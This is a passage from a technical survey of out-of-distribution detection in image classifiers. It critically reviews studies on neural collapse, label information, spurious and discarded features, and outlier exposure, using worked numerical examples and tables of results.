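Three later papers agree that Haas and colleagues found ID and OOD data easier to separate after scaling features to length one, but disagree on whether the scaling helped through neural collapse or despite it. Harun and colleagues credit them with showing that the scaling induces collapse, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* gives a similar account. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that they found separation harder when features were close to collapse, and that the scaling partly corrected this.

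Harun and colleagues' test doesn't settle the question. Scaling the projector's output to length one lowered NC1 from 0.579 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 68.9% to 65.1%, but it also removed differences in feature length. Müller and Hein showed that removing these differences after training, without changing the network, is enough to improve the Mahalanobis score.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* tested collapse more directly by adding CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between each feature and its class centre, to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier became more accurate, but the average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The paper attributes the drop to overly tight clusters, which reduce the margins between classes and distort the covariance used in the Mahalanobis score. The second effect is plausible because the score divides by variances that collapse makes very small, so errors in estimating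 them matter more. However, the evidence is weak because the drop is only about one point and the detector's final stage was trained on images from SVHN, which is also one of the three OOD test sets.

Peng and colleagues blame collapse for a different failure. As the spread within classes shrinks, nearly all the remaining variation lies in the subspace of the class means, and differences there can hide an unusual deviation in other directions. In the drawing, suppose a typical ID input lies 0.2 from its neighbours within the plane and 0.01 from them in height, for a total distance of 0.200. An OOD input that also differs by 0.2 within the plane but by 0.1 in height, ten times the typical amount, has a total distance of 0.224, which is only 12% greater.

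This problem arises only if collapse is uneven. If collapse were complete, and the typical distance within the plane also shrank to 0.01, the OOD input with a height of 0.1 would be seven times as far from its neighbours as an ID input is from its own, so it would be easy to detect.

Their remedy, D-KNN, splits each feature vector into a part inside the main subspace and a part outside it. It computes a nearest-neighbour distance for each part, divides each distance by its usual variation among ID inputs, and combines the two. The table gives FPR95 for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with the average over seven OOD collections in the last column.

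| Score | MNIST digits | SVHN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.01% | 87.2% | 85.3% | 50.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 31.3% | 42.1% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 44.3% | 42.3% | 72.1% |
| ViM | 97.0% | 69.8% | 79.1% | 86.2% |
| D-KNN | 2.3% | 32.0% | 35.6% | 26.7% |

The energy score detects practically all of the digits, but scores that measure distance have trouble with them. Masking by the main subspace can't fully explain this. The Mahalanobis score gives extra weight to directions in which ID features vary little, and ViM adds the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main subspace. Both should detect deviations that the nearest-neighbour score misses, yet they miss nearly every digit. The digits probably produce short feature vectors, as blank images did in Müller and Hein's tests. The nearest-neighbour score and D-KNN avoid that problem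 because they first scale features to length one.

Peng and colleagues also prove that errors vanish as collapse becomes complete, if the average OOD distance exceeds the average ID distance by a fixed gap. For a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 among ID inputs, the proof guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 4%. It gives no such guarantee for misses, because a difference in averages can come from a few extreme inputs while the rest look like ID data. On ImageNet, where collapse is harder to reach, D-KNN lowers average FPR95 only from 57.1% to 54.6%.

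These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they use different scores and change different things. Harun and colleagues compare layers using the energy score. *Don't Collapse Your Features* changes the training loss and uses a Mahalanobis score on features from two layers. Peng and colleagues don't vary the degree of collapse, so their results show that a better score helps but don't show whether less collapse would help.

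Results should also vary with the OOD data, because detection improves only if training contracts ID features more than OOD features. Suppose ID inputs follow N(0,1) along one feature direction and OOD inputs follow N(3,1), which gives an AUROC of 0.98. If training shrinks this direction tenfold for all inputs, the classes look tighter but the AUROC stays at 0.98. If both standard deviations instead shrink to 0.1 and the OOD mean moves to 0.1, the AUROC falls to 0.76. NC1 is the same in both cases because it depends only on ID data. The second case can occur when training discards whatever distinguished the OOD inputs from a known class.

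### When labels help

*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares features learned with and without class labels. It represents the ID data as a graph whose vertices are images, including cropped, blurred and recoloured versions. Without labels, the weight of the edge between two vertices is the probability that both are versions of the same original image. With labels, edges between versions of any two images from the same class get extra weight.

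The features come from the eigenvectors of the matrix of edge weights, after a correction for the total weight at each vertex. If every vertex has a total weight of 1, the j-th feature of an ID image is its entry in the j-th eigenvector times √λ_j, where λ_j is the eigenvalue. Du and colleagues prove that minimising a particular contrastive loss, which draws similar images together and pushes others apart, gives the same features. An OOD image isn't in the graph, so they compute its features from its similarities to the ID images. Its j-th feature is the similarity-weighted average of the entries in the j-th eigenvector, divided by √λ_j.

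A graph with two ID images can be solved by hand. Let a and b be photographs of different cats. Each has an edge of weight 0.8 to itself, and an edge of weight 0.2 connects them. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.6. The first eigenvector's entries are both 0.71, so the first feature doesn't distinguish the images. The second eigenvector's entries are 0.71 for a and −0.71 for b, so the second feature is 0.71 × √0.6 = 0.55 for a and −0.55 for b.

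Now add an OOD image of a fox, with similarity 0.8 to a and 0.2 to b. Its first feature is also 0.71, and its second is

(0.8 − 0.2) × 0.71 / √0.6 = 0.55.

The fox and a have identical features, so no detector can separate them. To include the labels, halve the old weights and add 0.25 to every edge, since both ID images show cats. The weights become 0.65 and 0.35, and the second eigenvalue falls to 0.3. If the fox's similarities keep their old proportions, only the second features change:

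| Training | Cat a | Cat b | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.55 |
| With labels | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0.77 |
| With labels that also pull in the fox | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0.39 |

Labels move the cats closer together and the fox farther away, so a cut at 0.58 now separates the fox from the cats. In the last row, the labels strengthen the fox's links to both cats as much as they strengthen a's own links. The fox's similarities become 0.65 and 0.35, and it again has the same features as a. The cats are equally close together in both cases, so the result again depends on how training changes the OOD image's features.

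Du and colleagues' theorem concerns the smallest error that any linear classifier makes when it separates ID from OOD features. They derive an upper limit on this error and prove that labels lower the limit by at least a constant times

[1 + s²(2N² − a²)] · c² / (N + M).

N and M are the numbers of ID and OOD vertices. The other terms are sums of squares: s² for the similarities between OOD and ID data, a² for the ID edge weights without labels, and c² for the connections between ID vertices and the labelled classes. Labels should therefore help most when OOD data are near the ID data, when the ID data have few connections without labels, and when each ID vertex has strong links to the labelled classes. In a simulation with three classes of 40 points, labels reduced the error from 0.09 to 0 for near OOD data. For far OOD data, the error was 0 with or without labels.

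They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without labels, and fitted the linear classifier using three quarters of each OOD collection. For CIFAR-10, the near OOD data, training with labels raised AUROC from 0.859 to 0.890. For SVHN, AUROC was above 0.999 even without labels.

The linear classifier was also fitted on 300,000 unrelated images, because a designer rarely has examples of the OOD data in advance. Labels then raised AUROC by 12.3 points for near OOD data and 6.1 points for far, in line with the theorem. The FPR95 results suggest the opposite. Labels lowered FPR95 by only 3.5 points for CIFAR-10, the near data (from 94.5% to 91.1%), but by an average of 7.4 points for the five far collections (from 76.9% to 69.5%).

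The formula also doesn't predict how much labels help. As unlabelled training progressed from 40 to 240 epochs, the square root of a² fell from 20,191 to 14,810, and the benefit of labels rose from 0.01 to 0.09. With 50,000 training images, this change in a² raises the term 2N² − a² by only about 4%, far too little to account for the ninefold increase in benefit. The theorem identifies a direction in which labels can help, but most of the effect must come from quantities that the simplified formula leaves out.

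### Which score suits which features

If the best score depends on the geometry of the features, a designer might be able to choose a score by measuring that geometry on ID data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this with convolutional networks and vision transformers, four ID datasets and many scores. They used eight measurements related to NC1, NC2 and NC3. The scores tended to rank similarly on networks with similar measurements, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Scores based on class means or on the boundaries between classes did better when features were more collapsed, and those based on gradients or on the shape of the ID data did better when features were less collapsed.

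They then trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks to predict a shortlist of good scores from the eight measurements, and applied it to ResNet-18 networks without any OOD data for those networks. Regret is how much worse the chosen score does than the best available one. The shortlist had 55–80% less regret than always using the strongest single score.

That figure overstates the benefit to a user because it is calculated using the best member of each shortlist, which nobody would know in advance. The error measure also comes from work on failure detection, which counts misclassified ID inputs as well as OOD inputs. Paplhám and colleagues found that methods that are good at one of these tasks may be poor at the other.

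Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, apply the idea behind NECO to gradients. The gradient of a network's largest logit shows how that logit would change if each weight changed slightly. In well-trained classifiers, inputs from the same class tend to have similar gradients, and inputs from different classes have nearly unrelated ones. GradPCA averages the gradients of each class and finds the subspace that these averages span, which has at most nine dimensions for ten classes after subtracting the overall mean. The score is the share of a new input's gradient that lies in this subspace:

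s(x) = ‖P·g(x)‖ / ‖g(x)‖,

where g(x) is the gradient minus the overall mean and P projects onto the subspace. The method depends on the gradients really having this class structure. Even then, an OOD input whose gradient lies in the subspace goes undetected, so the guarantees that Seleznova and colleagues derive are one-sided: they can certify that an input is OOD, but not that it is ID.

They also compared networks with similar accuracy, some pretrained on a large general dataset before learning from the ID data and others trained only on the ID data. GradPCA, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores tended to do best on the pretrained networks. Energy and other scores that look for abnormal outputs came closer to the best methods on the networks trained only on ID data. Pretraining favours keeping features that the ID labels alone don't require, which may explain why distances in feature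 space become more informative.

A different approach is to move features after training. If ID features lie close to class means, it seems natural to pull every test feature towards the nearest class and see how close it gets. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show why this can fail. Suppose an ID input scores 0.6 and an OOD input 0.5. If the pull raises the first to 0.7 and the second to 0.8, both look more like ID data, but their order is now wrong. When there are no ties,

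change in AUROC = share of ID–OOD pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled.

This follows from the definition of AUROC, so it holds for any change to a score, including one that comes from further training. For example, when collapse tightens the classes, AUROC rises only if more pairs become correctly ordered than become incorrectly ordered.

Wang and Xiao used ImageNet to choose a rule for moving features, and the rule raised AUROC there from 0.718 to 0.729 on separate validation data. The same rule lowered AUROC from 0.894 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10, from 0.843 to 0.838 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.881 to 0.875 on ImageNet-200. None of the 20,205 features they checked changed its nearest class as it moved, so features drifting to the wrong class did not cause the decline.

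For small changes, only pairs with nearly equal scores matter, because the others keep their order. Wang and Xiao tested this with a second, much smaller movement. In 14 of 15 runs, the closest 5% of pairs correctly indicated whether AUROC would rise or fall. The average over all pairs gave the wrong direction on all three datasets other than ImageNet. This check requires OOD examples or a stand-in for them, so a designer with only ID data can't use it to decide whether to move the features.

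The choice of score mattered much more than the movement of the features. On ImageNet, a version of the starting score that used all the classes had an AUROC of 0.73, well below MSP's 0.85. With the features unchanged, giving every class the same scale raised the AUROC to 0.87, and using the cosine similarity to the nearest class mean instead raised it to 0.90.

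## Spurious and discarded features

A score computed from a network's features gives the same value to any two inputs with the same features, so no score of this kind can distinguish inputs that differ only in properties the network discards. A network may discard a property that isn't needed to predict the class labels. It may also rely on something that merely accompanies a class, such as the water behind a bird.

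### The data-processing inequality

Let z be the features that a network computes from an input x, and let p_z and q_z be the distributions of z for ID and OOD inputs. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that

total variation distance between p_z and q_z ≤ total variation distance between p and q.

Accepting a region of feature space means accepting all the inputs that map to it, so every detector on features is also a detector on inputs. The best detector on features therefore can't have a lower sum of error rates, or a higher AUROC, than the best detector on inputs.

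Suppose inputs have two independent coordinates, each following N(0,1) for ID data. OOD inputs have the same spread, but their mean differs by 5 in the first coordinate and by 0.2 in the second. The network keeps only the second coordinate. The table gives the best possible detection results.

| | Both coordinates | Second coordinate only |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | above 0.999 | 0.56 |
| FPR95 | 0.04% | 93% |
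| Least possible sum of the two error rates | 1.2% | 92% |

The inequality limits only the best possible detector. A particular score may still work better on features than on raw inputs, as density models often do, because features can also remove variation that distorts the score.

### Backgrounds that predict the label

*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) treats an image as a combination of class features, such as a bird's beak and claws, and background features. If most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, a classifier can use the water to recognise them. Spurious OOD inputs, such as a boat on water, have a background from the training data but no object from a known class. Conventional OOD inputs, such as a cat indoors, have neither a background from the training data nor an object from a known class.

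In their mathematical model, the label y is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The class features u follow N(yμ, σ²I) and the background features v follow N(yν, τ²I). If the two classes are equally common, the best classifier's log-odds for a waterbird are

2μ·u/σ² + 2ν·v/τ².

Suppose an OOD input has class features perpendicular to μ, so they favour neither class. The first term is then zero, and the background alone determines the prediction. The second term can take any value, so a spurious OOD input can receive any confidence between 0 and 1. With a single background feature and ν = τ = 1, the classifier is 99% confident when v = 2.3. About one waterbird photograph in ten has a background value at least that high.

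A classifier trained across several environments to keep only relationships that hold in all of them can still rely on background features, because some combination of those features may have the same relationship to the label everywhere. Ming and colleagues prove their theorem for such classifiers. Suppose waterbirds have average background features (1, 0) at lakes and (0, 1) on coasts, with equal variance. The sum of the two features then predicts the label equally well in both places. Such a combination always exists if there are no more environments than background features and the environments' average backgrounds are linearly independent.

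The theorem proves only that confident errors exist, but the same model yields an error rate. In one example, the single class feature has means of 2 and −2 and the background feature has means of b and −b, both with variance 1. Spurious OOD inputs have a class feature of zero and the same backgrounds as ID inputs. If b = 0, MSP detects all of them. Its FPR95 is 8% at b = 0.5, 37% at b = 1 and 63% at b = 2.

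Ming and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 and the energy score on three datasets. Waterbirds contains birds over land or water, and its spurious OOD images are landscapes. The CelebA classifier distinguishes grey hair from other hair. Grey hair is more common among the men in the training data, so the spurious OOD images show bald men. ColorMNIST contains the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds, and its spurious OOD images show other digits on the same colours.

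| Training data | Share of images that fit the correlation | FPR95, spurious OOD | FPR95, conventional OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| Waterbirds | 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Waterbirds | 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| CelebA | 70% | 70.2% | 12.1% |
| CelebA | about 80% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| ColorMNIST | 50% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| ColorMNIST | 70% | 13.5% | 0.4% |
| ColorMNIST | 90% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

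The networks use the correlated features. On average, they classified 94% of water landscapes as waterbirds, 81% of land landscapes as landbirds and 87% of bald men as having grey hair.

But the correlation doesn't explain most of the errors on Waterbirds. At a correlation of 50%, the background carries no information about the label, yet the detector misses 60% of the landscapes. The increase to 74% at a stronger correlation is close to the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 12 points. Only ColorMNIST shows a clear increase for spurious OOD data. On Waterbirds, the error for conventional OOD data rises much more, from 19% to 51%, and the theorem does not cover those images.

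The choice of score matters more for conventional OOD data. At 70% correlation on Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score misses only 0.8% of these inputs, so the features must have kept a difference that the energy score doesn't use. For the landscapes, the Mahalanobis score still has an FPR95 of 69%, and the best score, which is based on correlations between features, has an FPR95 of 58%.

Zhang and Ranganath argued in 2023 that making a classifier robust to spurious correlations also improves its detection of unfamiliar classes. In the model above, this would mean weighting the training images so that each background is equally common in both classes. The best classifier then ignores the background, and MSP detects every spurious OOD input.

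Reweighting the training data to balance a spurious feature requires someone to identify and label that feature. The data must also contain every combination of class and spurious feature. If 90% of waterbirds appear over water, each waterbird over land needs nine times the weight of one over water. If all of them appear over water, reweighting can't help. Balancing the data may not be enough, as the 60% error on balanced Waterbirds data shows. Ming and colleagues also tested networks trained with several methods for learning relationships that hold across environments, and report that the results agree with their theory.

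### Features the labels never needed

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) consider training data from a single domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. Recognising that an image shows tissue would help a detector reject a handwritten digit, but it doesn't help a classifier tell one kind of tissue from another.

They divide an input x into domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of each other. In the training data, the label y depends only on x_y. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much one variable reveals about another, and is zero if they are independent. They assume that training minimises

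I(x; z) − β·I(z; y),

which compresses the input while keeping information about the label. Their theorem states that if z keeps all the label information and minimises this expression, then I(x_d; z) = 0.

In the proof, I(z; y) is the same for every z that keeps all the label information, so only I(x; z) is left to minimise. If the input determines both the features and the label, the smallest possible value of I(x; z) is the entropy of the label. The features attain this minimum only if they contain the label and nothing else. The label is independent of x_d, so the features are too.

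This argument is too strong, because it implies that the features also lose everything in x_y except the label, and real networks keep more than that. With only the label left, a detector could not recognise an unfamiliar kind of tissue either.

The theorem also tells us little about inputs from other domains, because its mutual information depends only on the training distribution. If x_d is constant there, I(x_d; z) is zero for every z, even when z is the whole input. Yang and colleagues exclude constants, so x_d must vary within the domain, as the shade of a tissue stain might. The theorem then means that ideal compression removes variation unrelated to the label, which is true for any dataset.

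Neither version of the theorem establishes what the network does with a digit. Suppose a network computes the feature x_y + 10·x_d, where x_y lies between 0 and 1, and x_d is 0 for all tissue images and 1 for all digits. Because x_d is always 0 in training, the feature has no mutual information with it there, yet the feature separates digits from tissue perfectly. The weight of 10 has no effect on the training loss, and weight decay would shrink it. Domain information may therefore disappear, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

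The experiments provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues used 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, food and yoga poses. They trained networks on two thirds of the classes in each dataset and used the remaining third as OOD data from the same domain. They used digits, house numbers, textures, chest X-rays and other images as OOD data from other domains. The table gives FPR95 for DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning on the single domain, averaged over the datasets except one of rocks.

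| Features | Score | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning | Nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| After fine-tuning | Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| After fine-tuning | MSP | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| Both, in two stages | Nearest neighbour | 65.2% | 3.2% |

The first two rows use the same kind of score on the same network, so fine-tuning must have made other domains harder to distinguish. But the features still contain most of the information a detector needs. In a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, MSP misses 96% of textures, while the Mahalanobis score misses only 13%. The abstract's figure of 53% for missed digits appears to be a mistake. In the detailed results, MSP misses 38% of digits, and 53% is its average over all the other domains.

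Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to relate error rates to mutual information. If two domains are equally common and a detector confuses them 10% of the time, the features must contain at least 0.53 bits about the domain. A higher error rate only lowers this minimum, so it can't show that the information is missing. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the mutual information I(x_d; z) is zero.

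Their remedy, in the table's last row, first uses the original DINOv2 features to reject images from other domains, then applies a score to the fine-tuned features. The first stage accepts 99% of the training images, but it works poorly for rocks because unusual training images, such as one of a marble countertop, push the cut-off too high. With a ResNet-50 as the second network, FPR95 for other domains is 52.5%, and it falls to 27.9% if the first stage accepts only 98%.

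*Beyond the Class Subspace*, the same group's follow-up of March 2026, makes the more defensible claim that training tends to weaken domain features. It measures how many directions the features use by their effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the directions' shares of the variance. In six of eight datasets, the effective rank is between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, a pattern close to neural collapse. In the rock and waste datasets, whose classes are visually varied, it is about 62 and 13 times the number of classes.

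The follow-up proves that the nearest-neighbour scores of ID and OOD inputs are close if the inputs differ little in the main class directions and vary little in other directions. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of scores must move to match the other. However, a small distance does not imply a low AUROC, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor reduces the distance without changing their order. In nearly all of the follow-up's tests, OOD images vary more outside the class directions than ID images do, and a suitably scaled score might detect this difference.

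To preserve such differences, the follow-up trains the network to reproduce parts of DINOv2's features that don't help distinguish the classes. For a ResNet-50, this lowers average FPR95 on other domains by 11.6 points with the Mahalanobis score and 12.9 with the nearest-neighbour score. Unlike the two-stage method, this method doesn't need DINOv2 after training.

### The invisible gorilla effect

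*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors in medical imaging tend to be better at detecting a foreign object when its colour resembles the part of the image that the classifier relies on. This is similar to a well-known psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

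Researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. Photographs with ink or colour charts served as OOD data. Across the skin-lesion collection and two industrial ones, they labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the foreign object, then tested 40 detection methods with 25 training runs each. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink.

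Photographs with red and black objects may differ in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts, making some black and others the colour of a lesion. The table shows the average drop in detectors' AUROC, in points, when the colour is unlike a lesion's.

| Type of method | Ink | Colour charts | Recoloured charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 based on features | 12.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 13 based on the classifier's outputs or last layer | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

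All 30 methods did better on the lesion-coloured charts than on the black ones. Feature-based methods lose more than the others on ink but about the same on charts, so Anthony and colleagues' conclusion that feature-based methods are affected more holds only for ink. Something else about the ink photographs may contribute to the difference.

A test with chest X-rays gives clearer evidence that the training task matters. The networks learned to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the OOD images had a small square added at a random position. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell by 6.3% on average as the square changed from bright to dark. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts in the training images, AUROC instead fell by 4.3% as the square changed from dark to bright.

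Discarded features don't seem to be the main cause, because the skin networks retain information about colour. Differences in colour tend to lie along directions in which ID features vary widely (a rank correlation of 0.47), and the Mahalanobis score gives these directions little weight. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods. Anthony and colleagues chose those directions using photographs of colour charts and tested their removal on ink, so the remedy needs some OOD examples, but not necessarily of the kind to be detected.

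### Unusual features, uncertain labels and OOD inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors built on classifiers are misconceived. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and scores such as MSP measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Neither shows whether the input came from another distribution.

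Their simplest counterexample is a network that distinguishes aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlap with those for cats, because its task did not require it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score detects the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Uncertainty is also unreliable for detection, since it can be high for ID images and low for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure about them although they are ID. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with OOD images, AUROC was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was close to chance.

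To estimate how much information the features lack, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features. Even with features from a very large DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult set of OOD images. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might do better on the same features. The data-processing inequality limits the best detector of any kind, and a linear one may not reach that limit.

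Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant directions. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to select the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. The directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer can't select useful directions without assuming something about q.

More ID data would not solve the problem. Some detectors use the disagreement among models that fit the training data, but this disagreement vanishes as the data grow, even though OOD inputs can still occur. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input is OOD. That probability depends on q and π, which can't be estimated from ID data, so their objection applies to any detector trained on ID data alone. They accept that adding an "anything else" class can work if its examples resemble the OOD inputs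 the system will receive.

The best reply is that many users only want to catch likely errors and don't need to know where an input came from. If a classifier labels 90% of slightly blurred photographs correctly, rejecting 1,000 of them prevents 100 errors but discards 900 correct answers. An uncertainty score that keeps most of the correct answers would be more useful, even if its AUROC for detecting blur were poor. Li and colleagues partly agree, since they say models should often adapt to such changes instead of flagging them.

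The reply is weaker for unfamiliar classes. A network that has no dog class mislabels every dog, so a score that accepts dogs as cats also fails to catch errors. Detectors also do not reliably single out the changes that cause the most errors. In the skin-lesion study, purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9. Across ink colours, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was only 0.39.

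## Training with outlier examples and unlabelled data

A detector trained on ID data alone depends on a guess about q, and the designer can replace part of that guess with data. The designer can use surrogate outliers, which are examples that stand in for OOD inputs during training. For the age-guessing app, these could be a large collection of photographs without faces. The designer can also use the images that people submit once the app is in use. These images are unlabelled, and an unknown share π of them are OOD.

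### What a classifier learns from surrogate outliers

The most direct method is to train a discriminator, a two-class classifier that tells ID inputs from surrogates. Let q_s be the density of the surrogates, and suppose the training set contains equal numbers of both. If the discriminator gives an input x the probability a of being ID, then x contributes

−p(x)·log a − q_s(x)·log(1 − a)

to the expected loss, up to a constant factor. The derivative with respect to a is zero when

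a(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q_s(x)].

Dividing the numerator and denominator by q_s(x) turns this into r/(r + 1), where r = p(x)/q_s(x). This value rises with r, so a perfectly trained discriminator ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does, with the surrogates in place of the real OOD data. If the numbers of ID and surrogate examples differ, the 1 becomes another positive constant, which doesn't change the ranking.

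Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this result to compare detectors that look unrelated. If the surrogates are uniform noise, for example, q_s is constant, so the discriminator ranks inputs as the density p does. In practice, a discriminator trained on CIFAR-10 and noise had an AUROC of 0.71 for SVHN house numbers and 0.35 for LSUN classroom photographs, while the density model PixelCNN++ had 0.07 and 0.89, although both separated CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly. The equivalence holds only for perfect training, and noise almost never resembles a photograph, so training against it leaves the discriminator's output on unfamiliar photographs largely to chance.

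### Adding the class probabilities

Other methods train the classifier itself on the surrogates. Let c(x) be the highest class probability x would have if it were known to be ID. With perfect training, each method's score depends only on a, c and the number of classes K.

| Training method | Score | Value with perfect training |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score pushed up on ID data and down on surrogates | energy score | ranks inputs as a does |
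| Extra background class for surrogates | 1 − background probability | a |
| Extra background class for surrogates | highest probability of a known class | a·c |
| Outlier exposure | MSP | a·c + (1 − a)/K |

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). This method trains the classifier to predict the correct label on ID inputs and equal probabilities for all K classes on surrogates. For a given x, the best prediction is the average of these two targets, weighted by a and 1 − a, which gives the formula in the table. Meinke and Hein's classifier uses the same formula but computes a from explicit density models.

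Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the difference between the scores with a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, and half of the training photographs show that side. The surrogates are poker chips, and poker chips are also the OOD data. With 20 countries, the scores are:

| Photograph | a | a·c | a·c + (1 − a)/K |
|---|---|---|---|
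| National side | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Poker chip | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Outlier exposure gives common sides and poker chips the same score. A threshold that accepts 95% of the coins must accept common sides, so it also accepts every poker chip. A discriminator avoids this problem. The product a·c also works here, but only by a narrow margin, because a poker chip is guaranteed to rank below a common side only if the discriminator gives it an ID probability below 0.05.

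### When surrogates differ from the OOD data

The ranking is optimal only if the surrogates resemble the OOD inputs that the detector receives. Suppose the age-guessing app receives three kinds of image: smooth-skinned close-ups, ordinary snapshots and blurred shapes. All three occur among the ID faces. The surrogates are landscapes, which mostly look like blurred shapes, but the submitted OOD images are mostly dolls, which look like smooth-skinned close-ups.

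| Kind of image | p | Surrogates q_s | OOD data met q | p/(p + q_s) | p/(p + q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth close-up | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary snapshot | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Blurred shape | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The discriminator learns the ranking in the fifth column. Its AUROC is 0.86 against the landscapes, which is the best possible, but 0.12 against the OOD images that the app receives. The ranking in the last column would reach 0.92 against those images. Thresholding p, which needs no surrogates, would reach 0.88, so the surrogates make detection worse in this case.

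Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments show a milder version of this. Their surrogates were about nine million photographs from OpenImages, shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. An older standard choice, the 80 million small images that Meinke and Hein used, had been withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The last column gives the average FPR95 over seven collections that the networks had not trained on.

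| Method | Score | OpenImages (surrogates) | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | MSP | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Energy training | a | 1.4% | 10.4% | 65.6% | 18.6% |
| Background class | a | 0.1% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| Background class | a·c | 1.7% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% |
| Discriminator trained with classifier | a | 0.0% | 4.7% | 77.5% | 19.6% |
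| Discriminator trained with classifier | a·c | 0.6% | 8.6% | 58.8% | 16.0% |
| Outlier exposure | a·c + (1 − a)/K | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% |

Training with surrogates greatly reduces the average error, and the choice of method matters much less than whether surrogates are used. But all three methods that use only *a* detect CIFAR-100 less well than an ordinary classifier trained without surrogates. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the discriminator's AUROC is 0.48, slightly worse than chance. A likely reason is that both CIFAR datasets were drawn from the same 80 million small images, so traces of how the images were shrunk distinguish either one from OpenImages but not from the other.

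Multiplying by c helps with CIFAR-100 because c doesn't depend on the surrogates. But it worsens detection of SVHN, where a alone is already very informative. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a·c as the safest choice when the OOD data are unknown.

The surrogates also changed the features. When the classifier shared all but its last layer with a discriminator, the average FPR95 of its MSP fell from 53.0% to 29.3%, although the classifier's own loss used only ID images. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the average FPR95 barely changed (67.6% against 67.2%).

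### Which surrogates help

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound on a detector's error on real data. The bound is the sum of the error on the training data, terms that shrink with good training and more examples, a constant, and a term for the mismatch between the outlier examples used in training and real OOD data. More than one detector may do as well as possible on the training data, and the mismatch term is the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the best detector for the real data.

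Yao and colleagues call one collection of surrogate outliers more diverse than another if it contains every kind of outlier in the other and at least one more. Fewer detectors fit the more diverse collection, so the largest disagreement cannot increase. Yao and colleagues conclude that diversity lowers the bound.

The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Suppose ID inputs lie between 0 and 1, OOD inputs lie near 2, and each available detector accepts a single interval. If all the surrogates lie near 3, a detector that accepts everything from 0 to 2.5 makes no training errors but misses every OOD input. Adding surrogates near 10 increases diversity but doesn't rule this detector out, whereas adding them near 1.5 does. The benefit therefore depends on where the new surrogates lie.

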